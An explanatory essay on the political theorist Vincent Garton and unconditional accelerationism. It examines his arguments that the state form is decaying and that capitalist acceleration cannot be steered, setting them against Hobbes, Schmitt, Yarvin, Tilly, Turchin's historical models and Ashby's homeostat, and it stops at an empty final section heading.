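# Vincent Garton: career, political theory and unconditional accelerationism

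## Garton's career and the debate Garton joined

Vincent Garton is a political theorist who studied at Cambridge. Between spring and June 2017, Garton published two short essays on capitalism and the state. They belong to accelerationism, a family of views that treat the self-reinforcing speed-up of capitalism and technology as the central fact of modernity. Garton helped found its unconditional strand (U/acc), whose members hold that this process has no political goal and that no collective action can steer it. In the first essay, *Leviathan Rots*, Garton argued that the state form itself is decaying. In the second, *Unconditional accelerationism as antipraxis*, Garton refused to draw a political programme from the theory.

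Garton's body of work is small and has been read mostly by other bloggers, but it has lasted. Wielgosz (2024), in the Polish journal article *Anty-polityka i Zewnętrze* ("Anti-politics and the Outside"), counts the antipraxis essay among U/acc's founding texts, while conceding that the movement was rather short-lived. Effective accelerationism, a pro-technology movement of the 2020s, has since brought the word "accelerationism" to a new audience, which gives readers another reason to return to what Garton meant by it.

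### Study and publications

The clearest public statement about Garton's studies comes from the philosophy blog Synthetic Zero, which published Garton's *‘Leviathan Rots’ (Excerpts)* in April 2017. The blog's introduction gave Garton's field as history and political theory at Cambridge, but its wording ("Vincent Garton PhD studies") doesn't make clear whether Garton had finished a doctorate or was still writing one.

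A University of Cambridge profile of a doctoral student called Vincent gives a fuller record and is very probably Garton's too. It lists a BA in Politics and International Relations (2010–13) and an MPhil in Political Thought and Intellectual History (2013–14). The student's doctoral research was on the concept of catastrophe in European political thought from the late nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century. It focused on Georges Sorel, the French theorist of myth and revolutionary violence; F. T. Marinetti, who founded Italian Futurism; and the German critical theorists Walter Benjamin and Theodor Adorno.

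The identification of Garton with the Cambridge student is inferred from their subject matter, which matches closely. Much of *Leviathan Rots* (Garton, 2017), an essay on Thomas Hobbes, traces the history of the word "catastrophe". It begins with a 1654 pamphlet by a Fifth Monarchist, one of the English sectarians who expected Christ's kingdom at any moment, and continues through the astrologers of the 1680s to the Lisbon earthquake and early geology. The Cambridge student had also written on South Korean developmentalism and the Hong Kong democracy movement, and Garton later published on China and Singapore. If the two are the same person, Garton came to Hobbes from the study of modern radicalism, not from specialist training in seventeenth-century sovereignty. Public sources do not give the thesis title, the date of any doctorate or the names of Garton's employers.

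*Leviathan Rots* was published online by Urbanomic, a small British philosophy press that had co-published the standard anthology of the field, *#Accelerate*, in 2014. Its footnotes suggest that Garton stood between academic political thought and the blog debate. They cite Hobbes, the jurist Carl Schmitt and the political philosopher Leo Strauss, along with an unpublished Tokyo dissertation on Hobbes's use of the Bible and a Nietzsche letter in Garton's own translation. Few others in the blog debate wrote with as much scholarly apparatus. The footnotes also cite several texts from the circle around the philosopher Nick Land and a post by Katastromancer, a blogger few historians of political thought would have cited.

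The antipraxis essay followed on Garton's own blog, Cyclonotrope, on 12 June 2017. (Wielgosz, the source for this date, calls the blog *Cyclonograph I*.) A third piece, *Excavating the Origins of Accelerationism*, was circulating by March 2019, when Matt Colquhoun, who blogs as Xenogothic, quoted it at length in *U/Acc Primer*.

Garton then turned to East Asia. The author page *Vincent Garton* at Palladium, a magazine of political and institutional analysis, lists two essays from 2020. The first, published on 5 February, discusses Jiang Shigong, a Chinese political theorist who envisions a world order centred on Chinese power. Garton wrote the second, *Singapore Is Failing at Digital Sovereignty* (2020), with Brandon Cheong, and it appeared on 24 June. It opens with the claim that rivalry between China and the United States has ended liberal hopes for a single open internet, and the magazine's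 summary presents China's digital sovereignty as the strategy that may endure. This focus on states that had restricted the internet fits a little oddly with Garton's work of 2017, when Garton expected flows of technology and capital to wear out the state. The new subject does not prove that Garton's views had changed, but it does show that Garton thought state power was worth close study.

Garton also remained engaged in the older argument. Xenogothic's (2021) list of the year's posts, *2021*, has an entry for 17 February with responses from Garton and the blogger Ed Berger in an exchange on accelerationism and the French philosopher Alain Badiou. Urbanomic's undated author note, *Vincent Garton*, describes Garton as a software engineer, analyst and independent researcher interested in the meeting point of aesthetics, technology and political economy, and in Chinese and continental philosophy.

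### "Accelerate the process"

Garton was wary of histories of accelerationism like the one that follows. In *Excavating the Origins*, as the *U/Acc Primer* quotes it, Garton remarked that accelerationism under that name was about a decade old, while its core was "impossibly ancient". Marx, the French theorist Jean Baudrillard and a writer named Hirato (presumably the Japanese Futurist poet Hirato Renkichi) had all felt modern life speed up, and none of them needed the others' books to feel it. A history of the word would therefore leave out most of accelerationism. The warning is reasonable, but the people Garton argued with in 2017 did share a reading list, and a newcomer cannot follow their arguments without it.

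The list starts with *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Its famous passage, reproduced on Neon Vagabond, a site of personal reading notes, is about what an opponent of capitalism should do. Deleuze and Guattari consider the economist Samir Amin's advice that poor countries withdraw from the world market. They then ask whether the revolutionary path might instead be to go further into the movement of the market, or, in a phrase they borrow from Nietzsche, to "accelerate the process". They write much of the passage as questions and hedge their suggestion with "perhaps". They leave readers to work out what the process is and who could accelerate it.

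Nick Land gave the boldest answer. Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, where he and the theorist Sadie Plant were central to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group that mixed French philosophy with cybernetics, science fiction and dance music. The critic Mark Fisher, later a mentor to the left accelerationists, was also a member. Cybernetics is the study of feedback, which is the best starting point for understanding "deterritorialization", Deleuze and Guattari's word for the loosening of fixed social structures.

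In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land used a thermostat to explain what Deleuze and Guattari meant by territorialization, the work of holding a system within a narrow range. A thermostat set to twenty degrees turns the heating on when the room cools to eighteen and off when it is back at twenty. This is negative feedback, because the device cancels any drift from its target. Deterritorialization is the opposite, a process in which drift produces more drift. For example, a firm might put its profits into better machines, undercut its rivals, earn more, and buy better machines still. That loop has no target, and nothing in it pulls the firm back to where it started. Marx's formula for capital, which Wielgosz cites in this connection, describes the same kind of loop, in which money buys commodities, their sale brings in more money, and the larger sum is reinvested.

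For Land, accelerationism has never really been about anything else. Land argued that a process that keeps speeding up leaves less and less time for political deliberation, so by the time a society begins to discuss the problem, it may already be too late to decide anything. Land compared this to a brake failure.

The thermostat is a useful illustration, but it covers only half of Deleuze and Guattari's account. They argued that capitalist societies dismantle old structures and also put up substitutes, often by reviving old codes and customs in artificial form. They called this second process reterritorialization. In an essay that Neon Vagabond excerpts, Fisher complained that Land had dropped it. Fisher pointed to Microsoft and Wal-Mart, near-monopolies that suppress the market turbulence Land admired. In the *U/Acc Primer*, Colquhoun cites the 2008 financial crisis, the Brexit vote and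 the election of Donald Trump, each of which looked like a rupture but left the underlying order in place.

If capitalism cannot do without its compensating half, it has thermostats of its own, and "nothing corrects the drift" is no longer true by definition. Whether anything corrects the drift becomes an empirical question about which loop is stronger, where and over what period. The thermostat comparison also doesn't show whether a correction, where one occurs, benefits anyone.

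### Left, right and unconditional

None of these people called themselves accelerationists in the 1990s. The British theorist Benjamin Noys introduced the word as a criticism in his book *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010). Noys applied it to thinkers who believed that the cure for a stalled capitalist present was more speed, and summed up Land's position as "Deleuzian Thatcherism". According to Colquhoun, Fisher then adopted the insult as a label for himself.

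The most persistent misunderstanding of accelerationism dates from that beginning. Many people think it means making capitalism worse so that it collapses sooner. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale replied, in a post quoted in the *U/Acc Primer*, that no one in the *#Accelerate* anthology held this view, including Land, who *likes* capitalism and doesn't want it to fall. Deleuze and Guattari thought that nothing had ever died of its contradictions. Fisher defined accelerationism more narrowly. In Fisher's view, capitalism broke up feudal ranks and then rebuilt them as classes, and the thing to accelerate is the breaking-up, which capitalism starts and then has to obstruct. Colquhoun, writing as Xenogothic (2019), adopted this definition outright in *Anomalous Worlds*.

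By then the field had split. Left accelerationism (L/acc) took its programme from a 2013 manifesto by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who argued that capitalism had begun to hold technology back and limit it to needlessly narrow uses. They therefore wanted the left to take control of technology's direction and use it to build a postcapitalist economy. Gordon (2021), in *Left Accelerationism, Transhumanism and the Dialectic*, groups the manifesto with recent works that claim a Marxist pedigree and rely heavily on the "fragment on machines", a passage about automation in Marx's notebooks.

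Right accelerationism (R/acc) goes back to Land's later writing and supports capitalism's escape from political control. Its followers overlap with those of neoreaction, the anti-democratic current around Land and the blogger Curtis Yarvin. Colquhoun insists that R/acc, properly speaking, describes a process, while neoreaction is a politics that some people attach to it. Colquhoun admits that hardly anyone on Twitter kept the two apart.

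Srnicek and Williams disagree with Land about whether technology and capitalism are two things or one. If they are two, Srnicek and Williams can hope to keep the machines and change their purpose. Land thinks they are one process, and that anyone who seizes the machinery also stops what made it grow. He therefore dismissed L/acc as a relapse into traditional socialism. A related disagreement is over who acts. The theorist Simon O'Sullivan, whom Colquhoun quotes, found in L/acc a collective, broadly communist subject, and in Land a machine process more or less oblivious to human beings.

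Garton and the other unconditional accelerationists were closer to Land on the facts but rejected both programmes. According to Wielgosz, they did not equate technology and capitalism as strictly as Land did, but treated their interdependence as one of the main parameters of the whole process. This claim is more plausible than Land's, but if the two are only closely linked, someone could conceivably separate them, and that possibility is enough for L/acc to get started. An unconditional accelerationist therefore needs to argue that nobody could separate them in practice.

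The strand took shape very quickly, and Garton was not the first to write about it. In late March 2017 Ed Berger, who ran the blog Deterritorial Investigations, published a post that also appeared on Synthetic Zero as *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017). Berger was already replying to critics on the left who complained that U/acc "lacks praxis", meaning theory applied as deliberate political action. Berger wrote that U/acc does reject praxis as the left uses the word, and that one could even call it "anti-praxis", but that it hardly opposes praxis in the broadest sense of acting in the world. *Leviathan Rots* was out by April, Land's introduction came in late May, and Garton's antipraxis essay followed in June. The complaint and the word were about eleven weeks old when Garton took them up, but Garton's essay became the statement that later writers quote.

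Noys suggested in e-flux (2025) that accelerationism may have been the first movement of thought of the social media age, with blogs for long arguments and Twitter for short, sharp ones. Participants formed their positions in replies to other people's posts, under pen names, which is why Wielgosz finds it hard to draw firm borders between the strands. Colquhoun presents U/acc as the theory underlying all the others, each of which adds its own condition, but Colquhoun was a partisan writing two years after the event. In *Nowhere Fast*, published as Xenogothic (2023), Colquhoun later complained that even many self-described accelerationists do not know what accelerationism claims.

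## The argument that the state form is decaying

Anyone who thinks that nobody can steer capitalism has to explain why the state, the most obvious candidate, can't. Garton addresses this in *Leviathan Rots*. Its prose owes something to horror fiction, but it makes an orderly argument about the history of political thought. Garton holds that Thomas Hobbes, who gave the modern state its classic justification, also exposed a flaw in it that no later theorist has repaired. Garton claims that the state as a form of organisation can disappear, just as individual states always have.

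### Hobbes and the Enthusiasts

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a decade of upheaval in England. He argued that people with no common power over them live in fear of one another, and so agree to obey a sovereign who keeps the peace. The book's frontispiece shows the sovereign as a giant whose body is made up of his subjects, towering over the countryside. Hobbes took the title from the Book of Job, where Leviathan is an armoured monster that breathes fire. He explained the choice in a single remark, that God calls the beast king of the proud.

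Carl Schmitt thought Hobbes's title, *Leviathan*, was a blunder. In a 1938 book, written when he was publicly a devoted supporter of the Nazi regime, Schmitt argued that Hobbes had built a rational theory of the state but chosen the wrong image for it. He blamed the image's Jewish associations for spoiling the theory, and blamed Spinoza for opening it to liberalism. Garton rejects this antisemitic fable but keeps its observation that the Leviathan of scripture has no equal on earth, yet is subject to God. That gave Hobbes a political problem, because anyone who claims to speak for God claims an authority higher than the state's.

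Hobbes called such people Enthusiasts and, by Garton's count, returned to them in at least five chapters. His concern was practical, because he traced the Civil War to the sects that multiplied once ordinary people could read the Bible in English and interpret it for themselves. His remedy was to make the sovereign the final interpreter of scripture, so that nobody could invoke a higher authority against the sovereign. Garton remarks that liberals who find this repellent usually want some limit on thought too when they are under enough pressure.

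This remedy gives the state a religion of its own, because the state now rules on which religion is true. In quiet times this hardly matters, but in an emergency, when prophets or revolutionaries are winning followers, officials have to divide subjects into the good and the evil and denounce the enemy as furiously as the enemy denounces them. Garton borrows a point from Leo Strauss here. Hobbes wanted both a political philosophy free of passion and a rule that would hold in the most extreme circumstances. A rule can't hold in those circumstances unless passion supports it, so the state that was meant to stand above the sects becomes an armed sect itself.

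Sects develop in the opposite direction. The sociologist Max Weber described how a band of followers around an inspired leader gradually acquires rules, offices and officials, a process he called the routinisation of charisma. Garton's examples are the early Christians, who became the Catholic Church, and the Raëlians, a UFO religion whose organisers came to regulate access to a revelation that the first members had received directly. On this view, most of human politics consists of sects hardening into states and states under threat turning back into sects.

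### Restoring the sovereign, or replacing it

Schmitt's answer to the weakness of the state is stronger than his reading of Hobbes. He thought the parties of a pluralist society were dividing the state among themselves. If any organised faction can take part of it, the state protects nobody in particular, and nobody is left to decide between rival claims that cannot be reconciled. Schmitt wanted a state strong enough to sustain itself, which he distinguished from one that intervenes in every sphere of life.

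Nick Land worried more about the state taking too much than about it being weak. In "The Dark Enlightenment", a founding text of neoreaction, he assumed that governments consist of people, who will look after themselves, and asked what could stop the sovereign from devouring society. The question is a good one because a constitution restrains rulers only if somebody has both the power and a reason to enforce it.

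Garton replies to both that Hobbes had already tried for a modest sovereign, one that would deal with law and ethics and leave mathematics alone. Hobbes could not keep it modest, because the danger he feared began in people's beliefs, and a sovereign that has to survive every danger must eventually intervene in beliefs too. Schmitt's distinction, which he drew on the eve of the Third Reich, also failed.

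Garton, drawing on historians of political thought, argues that Jean-Jacques Rousseau was always close to Hobbes, even though he seems to offer the obvious alternative of siding with the people against the sovereign. In a letter of 1767, Rousseau wrote that the great problem of politics was to place the law above man. He doubted that anyone could solve it, and saw no tolerable middle way between the most austere democracy and "the most perfect Hobbism". Radical democrats in power have run into the same difficulty. The Montagnards of the French Revolution and the Leninists both decided that the old society had corrupted the people, who would need political education before they could govern themselves, and in both cases the education and the dictatorship that provided it never ended.

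Garton calls this figure the relative Enthusiast. Relative Enthusiasts appeal to something higher than the state, whether God or the true will of the people. Once they win, they become its official interpreters and have to silence the next person who claims to hear it directly. Garton says they therefore build a state "by sociological inevitability".

Garton infers that the state "as such" is a "demonic machine" from what a state must do under the worst threat imaginable. The argument supports a weaker claim, that any state will start to police belief if people push it hard enough. That is enough to refute anyone who promises a sovereign that will stay limited whatever happens, but it doesn't establish how often states reach that point or whether they can come back from it. During the Second World War the British government detained people without trial and postponed a general election, yet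 in July 1945 voters removed the wartime prime minister. Garton could fairly answer that Britain faced an enemy abroad, while Hobbes feared believers at home, but this would narrow the claim to civil conflicts over ultimate authority. "Inevitability" is also too strong, since Weber described a tendency, which allows exceptions.

### Patchwork

Curtis Yarvin, writing as Mencius Moldbug, proposed a different way to restrain the sovereign, by having many sovereigns. His *Patchwork* (2008) imagines a world of tens or even hundreds of thousands of small independent countries. Under this system, called neocameralism, a joint-stock corporation would govern each country without regard to its residents' opinions, and residents who disliked their government would leave. Xenogothic's *State Decay* (2018) quotes a summary of the design as all "exit" and no "voice".

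The proposal answers Land's question without relying on virtuous rulers. A corporation that mistreats its residents loses them and their payments, and residents can credibly threaten to leave when there are thousands of other countries to choose from. In his early writing, Yarvin also argued that autocracy would succeed only under certain conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* attacks the later Yarvin for reassuring people about a real strongman who meets none of those conditions.

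Garton defends Yarvin's patchwork against the charge of fascism, a defence Xenogothic later repeated. Fascists want a universal state and endless conquest, whereas patchwork is a plan for permanent division, with precedents in the medieval French resistance to the Holy Roman Emperor and in the rule that each prince settles the religion of his own territory. But Garton objects that Yarvin tries to escape the state by making more states, and argues that competition between states favours states. In China, the Qin emerged from warring kingdoms and built an empire. Alexander's empire rose out of the Greek city-states, and the rivalries of Renaissance Italy produced "reason of state", the doctrine that a government's survival overrides ordinary morality.

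Only the Chinese case fits well, because one competitor there absorbed the others. Alexander's Macedon was a kingdom on the edge of the Greek world, so it better illustrates how a large neighbour can conquer a patchwork. The Italian cities produced a doctrine but no empire. The phrase "favours states" covers all three cases because it could mean that competition makes states larger, more ruthless, or harder to do without.

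Historians now have data on the size of states but disagree about how to interpret it. *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), by Scott Abramson, covers every European state between 1100 and 1790. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres to about 290, although a few very large states raised the average. Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had already survived a century, one at the seventy-fifth percentile of size was roughly a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the twenty-fifth. Abramson attributes this to wealth, because a rich town could hire soldiers before mass conscription. Fifteenth-century Venice, for example, had revenues 60 per cent greater than those of France.

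In *War Did Make States*, Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) matched Abramson's maps with a list of 346 wars between states from 1490 to 1790. They confirmed that large states disappeared more often overall. In wartime, however, small states died far more often than large ones. The reverse was true in peacetime, because many states disappeared for reasons unrelated to war, such as dynastic unions. A patchwork can therefore last for centuries, longer than Garton's examples suggest, but war endangers its smaller members. Garton's objection still holds in this respect, because every patch is sovereign and nobody above them can keep the peace.

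### Nietzsche and the absolute Enthusiast

Garton thinks that restoring, democratising and multiplying the state all lead back to Hobbes, so the mistake must lie in something they share. They all treat the state as a place of order that keeps chaos out. Garton finds the alternative in Friedrich Nietzsche, drawing on the historian Hugo Drochon and on *The Thirst for Annihilation*, which Land wrote in 1992, long before turning to Hobbes. Much of the essay uses Land's early work to argue against Land's later work.

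Nietzsche traces the state to conquest rather than a contract. A band of conquerors imposes itself on a population and arranges it in a pyramid, with slaves at the bottom. War produces the state and continues inside it between the ranks, so the state does not end the war of all against all. Garton's example of a state that openly acknowledged this war is ancient Sparta, which declared war on its own subjects every year. The work of two modern historians supports the argument. Sanjay Subrahmanyam observed that elites migrating across the continent helped found many states of early modern Asia. Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, explained the rise of large empires as the result of an arms race between nomads and the farming peoples they raided.

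Garton concludes from this that if the state is a passing product of war, it is "disposable and contingent", and nothing guarantees that war will continue to require it. He replaces Yarvin's patchwork of states with an "infectious patchwork within the state", which continually dissolves the state from the inside and leaves no smaller states behind.

The absolute Enthusiast is part of this argument. Relative Enthusiasts need the state, first as an enemy and then as a prize, whereas the absolute Enthusiast is indifferent to it, "even ironical", and does not seek to rule. Garton calls this figure a force of obsolescence rather than destruction, which means roughly that it makes the state outdated instead of attacking it.

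It is hard to say who or what the absolute Enthusiast is. Garton describes a swarm and a form of subjectivity beyond political comprehension, but his closing lines describe a "theoretical orientation" that waits expectantly on the processes already tearing Leviathan apart. If absolute Enthusiasts are people who act together, Weber's rule ought to apply to them, and they will develop formal offices within a generation. The rule does not apply if the phrase names an attitude, but an attitude does nothing to the state, so only the processes can break it up. This second reading fits the essay better and leads directly to antipraxis. It also makes the case for decay depend entirely on whether those processes are breaking up the state as Garton says.

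### Does war dissolve states or build them?

The state's origin in war tells us little about how long it will last. Charles Tilly, in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, started almost exactly where Garton's Nietzsche does and reached the opposite conclusion. Tilly rejected the social contract as a description of European history and compared governments to protection rackets, which create a threat and then charge for reducing it. But he argued that "war makes states". Rulers who wanted to beat their rivals needed money, so they taxed their subjects and cultivated people who could lend to them. To do this year after year they needed officials and a monopoly of force, and so they created the modern state without intending to.

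Tilly took a calculation from the economic historian Frederic Lane that shows why a racket can be so durable. If a prince can hold off his enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds, and can extract 75 million in taxes, he keeps 25 million. A merchant who pays 10 pounds of those taxes may also come out ahead if foreign competitors have to pay their own princes 15 pounds each for the same access to markets. Both then have a stake in the arrangement, though neither consented to it in Hobbes's sense. Tilly admitted that the essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name". Others, including Turchin, have since looked for evidence.

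*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) divides Africa and Eurasia into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres and simulates three thousand years of war. Every farming square begins as an independent society. Each may have institutions that help large numbers of people cooperate, such as a professional bureaucracy, but these are hard to maintain, and a society loses them far more easily than it gains them. A society's power is 1 + βUS, where S is its size in squares, U is the average number of such institutions per square, and β sets how much those institutions add to power. Defenders on high ground get a bonus. The chance that an attack succeeds is the attacker's power minus the defender's, divided by the sum of the two. An attacker three times as strong as its target therefore wins half the time, and an attacker weaker than its target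 never wins. The winner annexes the square, and the losers may adopt the winner's institutions. They become more likely to do so as military technology spreads outward from the Eurasian steppe, the home of horse warfare.

In this model, a state can break up at any step, with a probability that rises with its size and falls with the number of institutions it has. Without war, these institutions would stay rare and large states would rarely form. War therefore counteracts decay, which is nearly the opposite of Garton's view.

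The team compared the results with historical maps of states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE, using 7,941 data points. The model accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in where and when such states existed. The figure fell to 16 per cent when the researchers removed the effect of military technology, and to 17 per cent when they scattered the technology at random instead of starting it at the steppe. The 65 per cent result is impressive for a model with twelve parameters, but the model covers only very large states and does not explain how the first states arose.

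Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) ran a second, broader test in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, using a databank of 373 societies in 35 regions from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. They examined which of 17 possible causes, including trade, irrigation, class division and belief in punishing gods, predicted a society's size, hierarchy and specialised government a century later. The spread of cavalry and iron was by far the strongest predictor. Farming also mattered, as did, less strongly, the general sophistication of weapons and armour. The largest empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry reached their part of Eurasia.

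The best models explained around 90 per cent of the variation, but some of that is because societies resemble what they were a hundred years earlier. With that effect excluded, the models explained between 58 and 71 per cent. Iron also made better farm tools, so the leading predictor is not purely military, although Turchin and colleagues found that horses predicted the largest empires better than iron did. They call for much fuller sampling of Africa and the Americas. Stateless people on the steppe invented mounted warfare, so part of the pressure that made states came from outside them, as Subrahmanyam's account of migrants and Garton's of nomads would suggest. That detail favours Garton, but the pressure still produced larger states.

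*The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* describes many societies that lost scale and complexity, some through several cycles of expansion and collapse, but reports that increases were more common than decreases. The state form could therefore keep returning even if societies periodically collapse.

Two steps in Garton's argument are in tension. Garton cites the same 2009 article by Turchin first against Yarvin, to show that competition between states strengthens them, and then as part of the case for decay, to show that states are secondary products of war. If the first point is right, war has mostly strengthened states, so Garton needs some reason to think that war, or whatever has taken its place, now weakens them.

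Europe since 1914 is the best place to look for signs that the state form is decaying. Cederman and colleagues measured how concentrated the continent's territory was by summing the squares of each state's share of the total area. The result is the chance that two randomly chosen places lie in the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790. In a second atlas, which runs to 2003, it stayed above 0.3 through the nineteenth century and began to fall when the multiethnic empires collapsed after the First World War. By the time the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had broken up, it had fallen to 0.17. The territorial consolidation that Tilly described therefore stalled, and the researchers suggest nationalism and new norms against conquest as reasons.

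But the people who left those empires founded states of their own, with borders, taxes and armies. Europe became more like a patchwork, though one of nation-states and not corporations, and nothing in the map suggests that the state form was dissolving. If it is dissolving, the cause must be something that a map of borders does not show. Garton points to "mass production and mass flows of politics" and to a technological capitalism that overwhelms the state, but he describes no state that has lost a function to them. Turchin's data stop at 1900, so they cannot settle whether this is happening. The last step of the argument therefore remains a conjecture that capitalism will dissolve the state form, which survived three thousand years of war.

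## The argument that acceleration cannot be steered

In *Unconditional accelerationism as antipraxis*, Garton argues that nobody, inside or outside government, can govern the acceleration of capitalism, and that theorists who ask how to govern it have misunderstood what it is. Antipraxis does not depend on the death of the state, since a state could last for centuries without controlling where technology and capital are going.

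### Three answers to "What is to be done?"

Lenin made the question "What is to be done?" famous as the title of a 1902 pamphlet. Garton calls it the fundamental question of praxis and considers how accelerationists have answered it. The *U/Acc Primer* quotes from his discussion at length.

One answer is that people should make things worse so that they get better. Garton finds this uninteresting, and agrees with the critic who compared its believers to a child on a runaway train pretending to be the driver. But he thinks the critics object too strongly, because the idea is far older than accelerationism. Charles Fourier, the early French socialist, prophesied catastrophe, and Leninists expected the contradictions of capitalism to intensify. A hundred years ago people called this catastrophism, and Garton thinks a belief with such a hold on modern radicals deserves more than ridicule.

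Srnicek and Williams answer that the left should win political hegemony, meaning lasting influence over institutions and common sense, and use it to direct technology. Garton calls them managerialists. He argues that they have dropped the idea that conditions must first get worse but still promise a better society, which they now place immediately ahead. He considers this the most extreme form of humanism because it sets no limit on the human power to remake the world.

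Garton uses "humanism" to mean the habit of treating all thought as a way to solve humanity's problems. A humanist starts from a coherent human subject, explains the world in terms of the power people hold over one another, and sets out to design a better society. Humanists never dispute the ends, which reduces thinking to "a series of technical questions". Garton himself dismisses the question.

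Garton rejects the objection that he must be telling people to do nothing. He replies that "do nothing" would still answer the question of what to do, and would be "the most numbly tedious answer of all". He considers "unidirectional human agency", by which he seems to mean action that tries to direct the whole process toward one chosen end, basically unimportant beside the accumulation of capital, the growing complexity of society and an apparently indifferent universe. He illustrates this with a line from Marinetti, whose 1909 Futurist manifesto ends by hurling defiance at the stars, but in Garton's version the stars return only contempt.

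That leaves two pieces of advice, "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go". The first is the motto of the occultist Aleister Crowley. Garton reasons that if the world will "route around our decisions" whatever they are, there are no grounds for commanding one decision over another. The unconditional accelerationist may therefore pursue whatever she thinks good, right or interesting, provided she sees the irony that "the primary ends that are served are not her own". A programmer might write free software to weaken a monopoly and later find the monopoly selling cloud services that run on it. "Let go" means giving up the expectation of control. Ed Berger had used the same phrase in March, when he urged readers to let go of the mechanisms that leave people unequipped for what is coming.

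Antipraxis is more permissive than its name suggests. Someone who does as she wills may join a union or campaign for Srnicek and Williams, and Garton can object only to what she expects to come of it. He opposes "not … the practice, but … the very capacity to regulate" acceleration. His argument therefore depends on whether people lack that capacity, and his appeals to silent stars and "Olympian laughter" cannot establish that they do.

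### A sensation before a doctrine

*Excavating the Origins of Accelerationism* suggests that the theory might yield no programme because accelerationism is primarily a sensation, which nobody can implement, and only secondarily a set of ideas. Land had called his own early philosophy more a "jangling of the nerves" than a body of doctrine, and Garton says the same of accelerationism. In his account, the sensation comes with industrial capitalism wherever capitalism spreads, and is no more a reading of Nietzsche than capitalism is a reading of Adam Smith, though Western writers may have been unusually eager to turn it into philosophy.

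The German historian Reinhart Koselleck had described something similar. Cunningham (2015), in *A Marxist heresy?*, quotes his view that the modern experience of time is marked by the expectation that the future will be different and the feeling that one's own age moves faster than earlier ones. Koselleck dated this change to around the second half of the eighteenth century. He also helped edit the *Geschichtliche Grundbegriffe*, a dictionary of political concepts. Garton imagines a future entry in it on accelerationism that would be learned about the term but a disastrous guide to accelerationism itself.

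Koselleck dates the feeling of being overtaken by events to the eighteenth century, which is a problem for antipraxis. If he is right, people felt this way while governments were learning to vaccinate populations, build sewers and regulate banks, so the feeling can evidently accompany growing control over particular things. Land's argument that societies are running out of time to deliberate is a more definite reason for pessimism, since one can at least check it case by case by comparing how fast a problem develops with how fast institutions respond.

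### Complexity and the homeostats

In a post on Synthetic Zero on 28 March 2017, Berger argues more fully that control must fail. In the comments, he refers a reader to two earlier posts by Garton, "Acceleration Without Conditions" (8 March) and "The Missing Homeostat" (18 March), so Garton's part in U/acc did not begin as a response to Berger's post.

Berger objects to "collective means of intervention" partly for political reasons, but mainly because he thinks such intervention is impossible in the long run. He borrows the idea of a control hierarchy from Yaneer Bar-Yam, who studies complex systems. In a control hierarchy, all communication passes through a chain of superiors, which works while the people at the top can follow what they are coordinating. But trade encourages new technology, new technology lowers prices and widens trade, and both unsettle older customs and firms. As organisations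 have to respond to more kinds of events, networks replace hierarchies. Bar-Yam concludes that each supervisor will have to oversee fewer people. Berger goes much further and concludes that collective control will become all but impossible.

Berger expects left accelerationists to reply that they favour decentralised planning. He answers that any planner needs society to be sorted into categories that officials can observe and act on, which the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility. The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued that knowledge in a changing economy is too scattered for planners to collect, and Berger cites Kevin Carson, a libertarian writer, for the view that large corporations face the same problem.

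His most striking example comes from Ross Ashby, a British cybernetician who built a machine called the homeostat in 1948. Berger quotes an earlier version of an essay by the sociologist of science Andrew Pickering. In the published version, *Islands of Stability*, Pickering (2014) explains that each homeostat turned an incoming electric current into an outgoing one. If the current inside it rose too high, a relay tripped and rewired the device at random. Ashby connected several so that the output of each fed the others, and they kept rewiring themselves until the currents died down. Four fully connected devices with 25 possible states each could settle within a couple of seconds. A hundred would need vastly longer than the age of the universe. Even if 99 of them came to rest, the last would probably set the others off again.

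Four devices have 25⁴, or 390,625, combined settings, while a hundred have 25¹⁰⁰, a number with 140 digits. But the length of the search depends on what share of those settings is stable, and a simplified version shows why that share falls so sharply as devices are added. In this version, a random setting has an even chance of suiting any one device, and the machine tries one combined setting a second, stopping only when every device is suited at once. Four devices will take 2⁴ seconds on average, or 16. A hundred will take 2¹⁰⁰ seconds, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. If the devices are disconnected, so that each can keep a setting that suits it whatever the others do, all hundred will be at rest after about eight seconds on average.

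The impossibility therefore comes from connecting every part to every other part. Ashby saw this and, since animals do adapt within a lifetime, concluded that the parts of the brain and the world must be only sparsely connected.

Pickering applies the same lesson to politics. At the Free University of New York, founded in 1965, anyone could join the weekly policy meetings. These went on for hours, and one member sometimes won by outlasting everybody else. The Occupy movement later had similar trouble reaching agreement. Pickering thinks such groups have a homeostat problem, because too many people have to settle too many things with one another. Institutions solve it by limiting participants and connections. He finds his own university's methods repellent (managers sit in a separate building, and staff have no access to mass email lists) but admits that they work. He offers a gentler model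 from Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, whose designs have units of an organisation exchange proposals and vetoes until they reach a settlement, without everyone having to deal with everyone else.

Berger and Pickering draw opposite conclusions from the same machine. Berger believes that making society simple enough to manage would mean restricting the movement of people, goods and money, and holding back invention. That may be true of a government that wants to manage everything, but Beer's designs limit how many people have to agree before something happens, without restricting anyone's travel or trade.

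Random search is also a poor model of most politics. Legislators remember what failed, copy other countries, and keep a law that works while they amend another. In a related objection under the post, a commenter whom Berger addresses as R.S. argued that left accelerationists need not accept that Ashby's results hold for systems made of human beings, who handle enormous complexity with simple rules of thumb. The homeostats do resemble a political programme that must redesign energy, finance, work and culture together because each change upsets the rest, and L/acc comes closer to that than most parties do. The example has much less force against reformers who change one thing at a time.

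### The left-accelerationist reply

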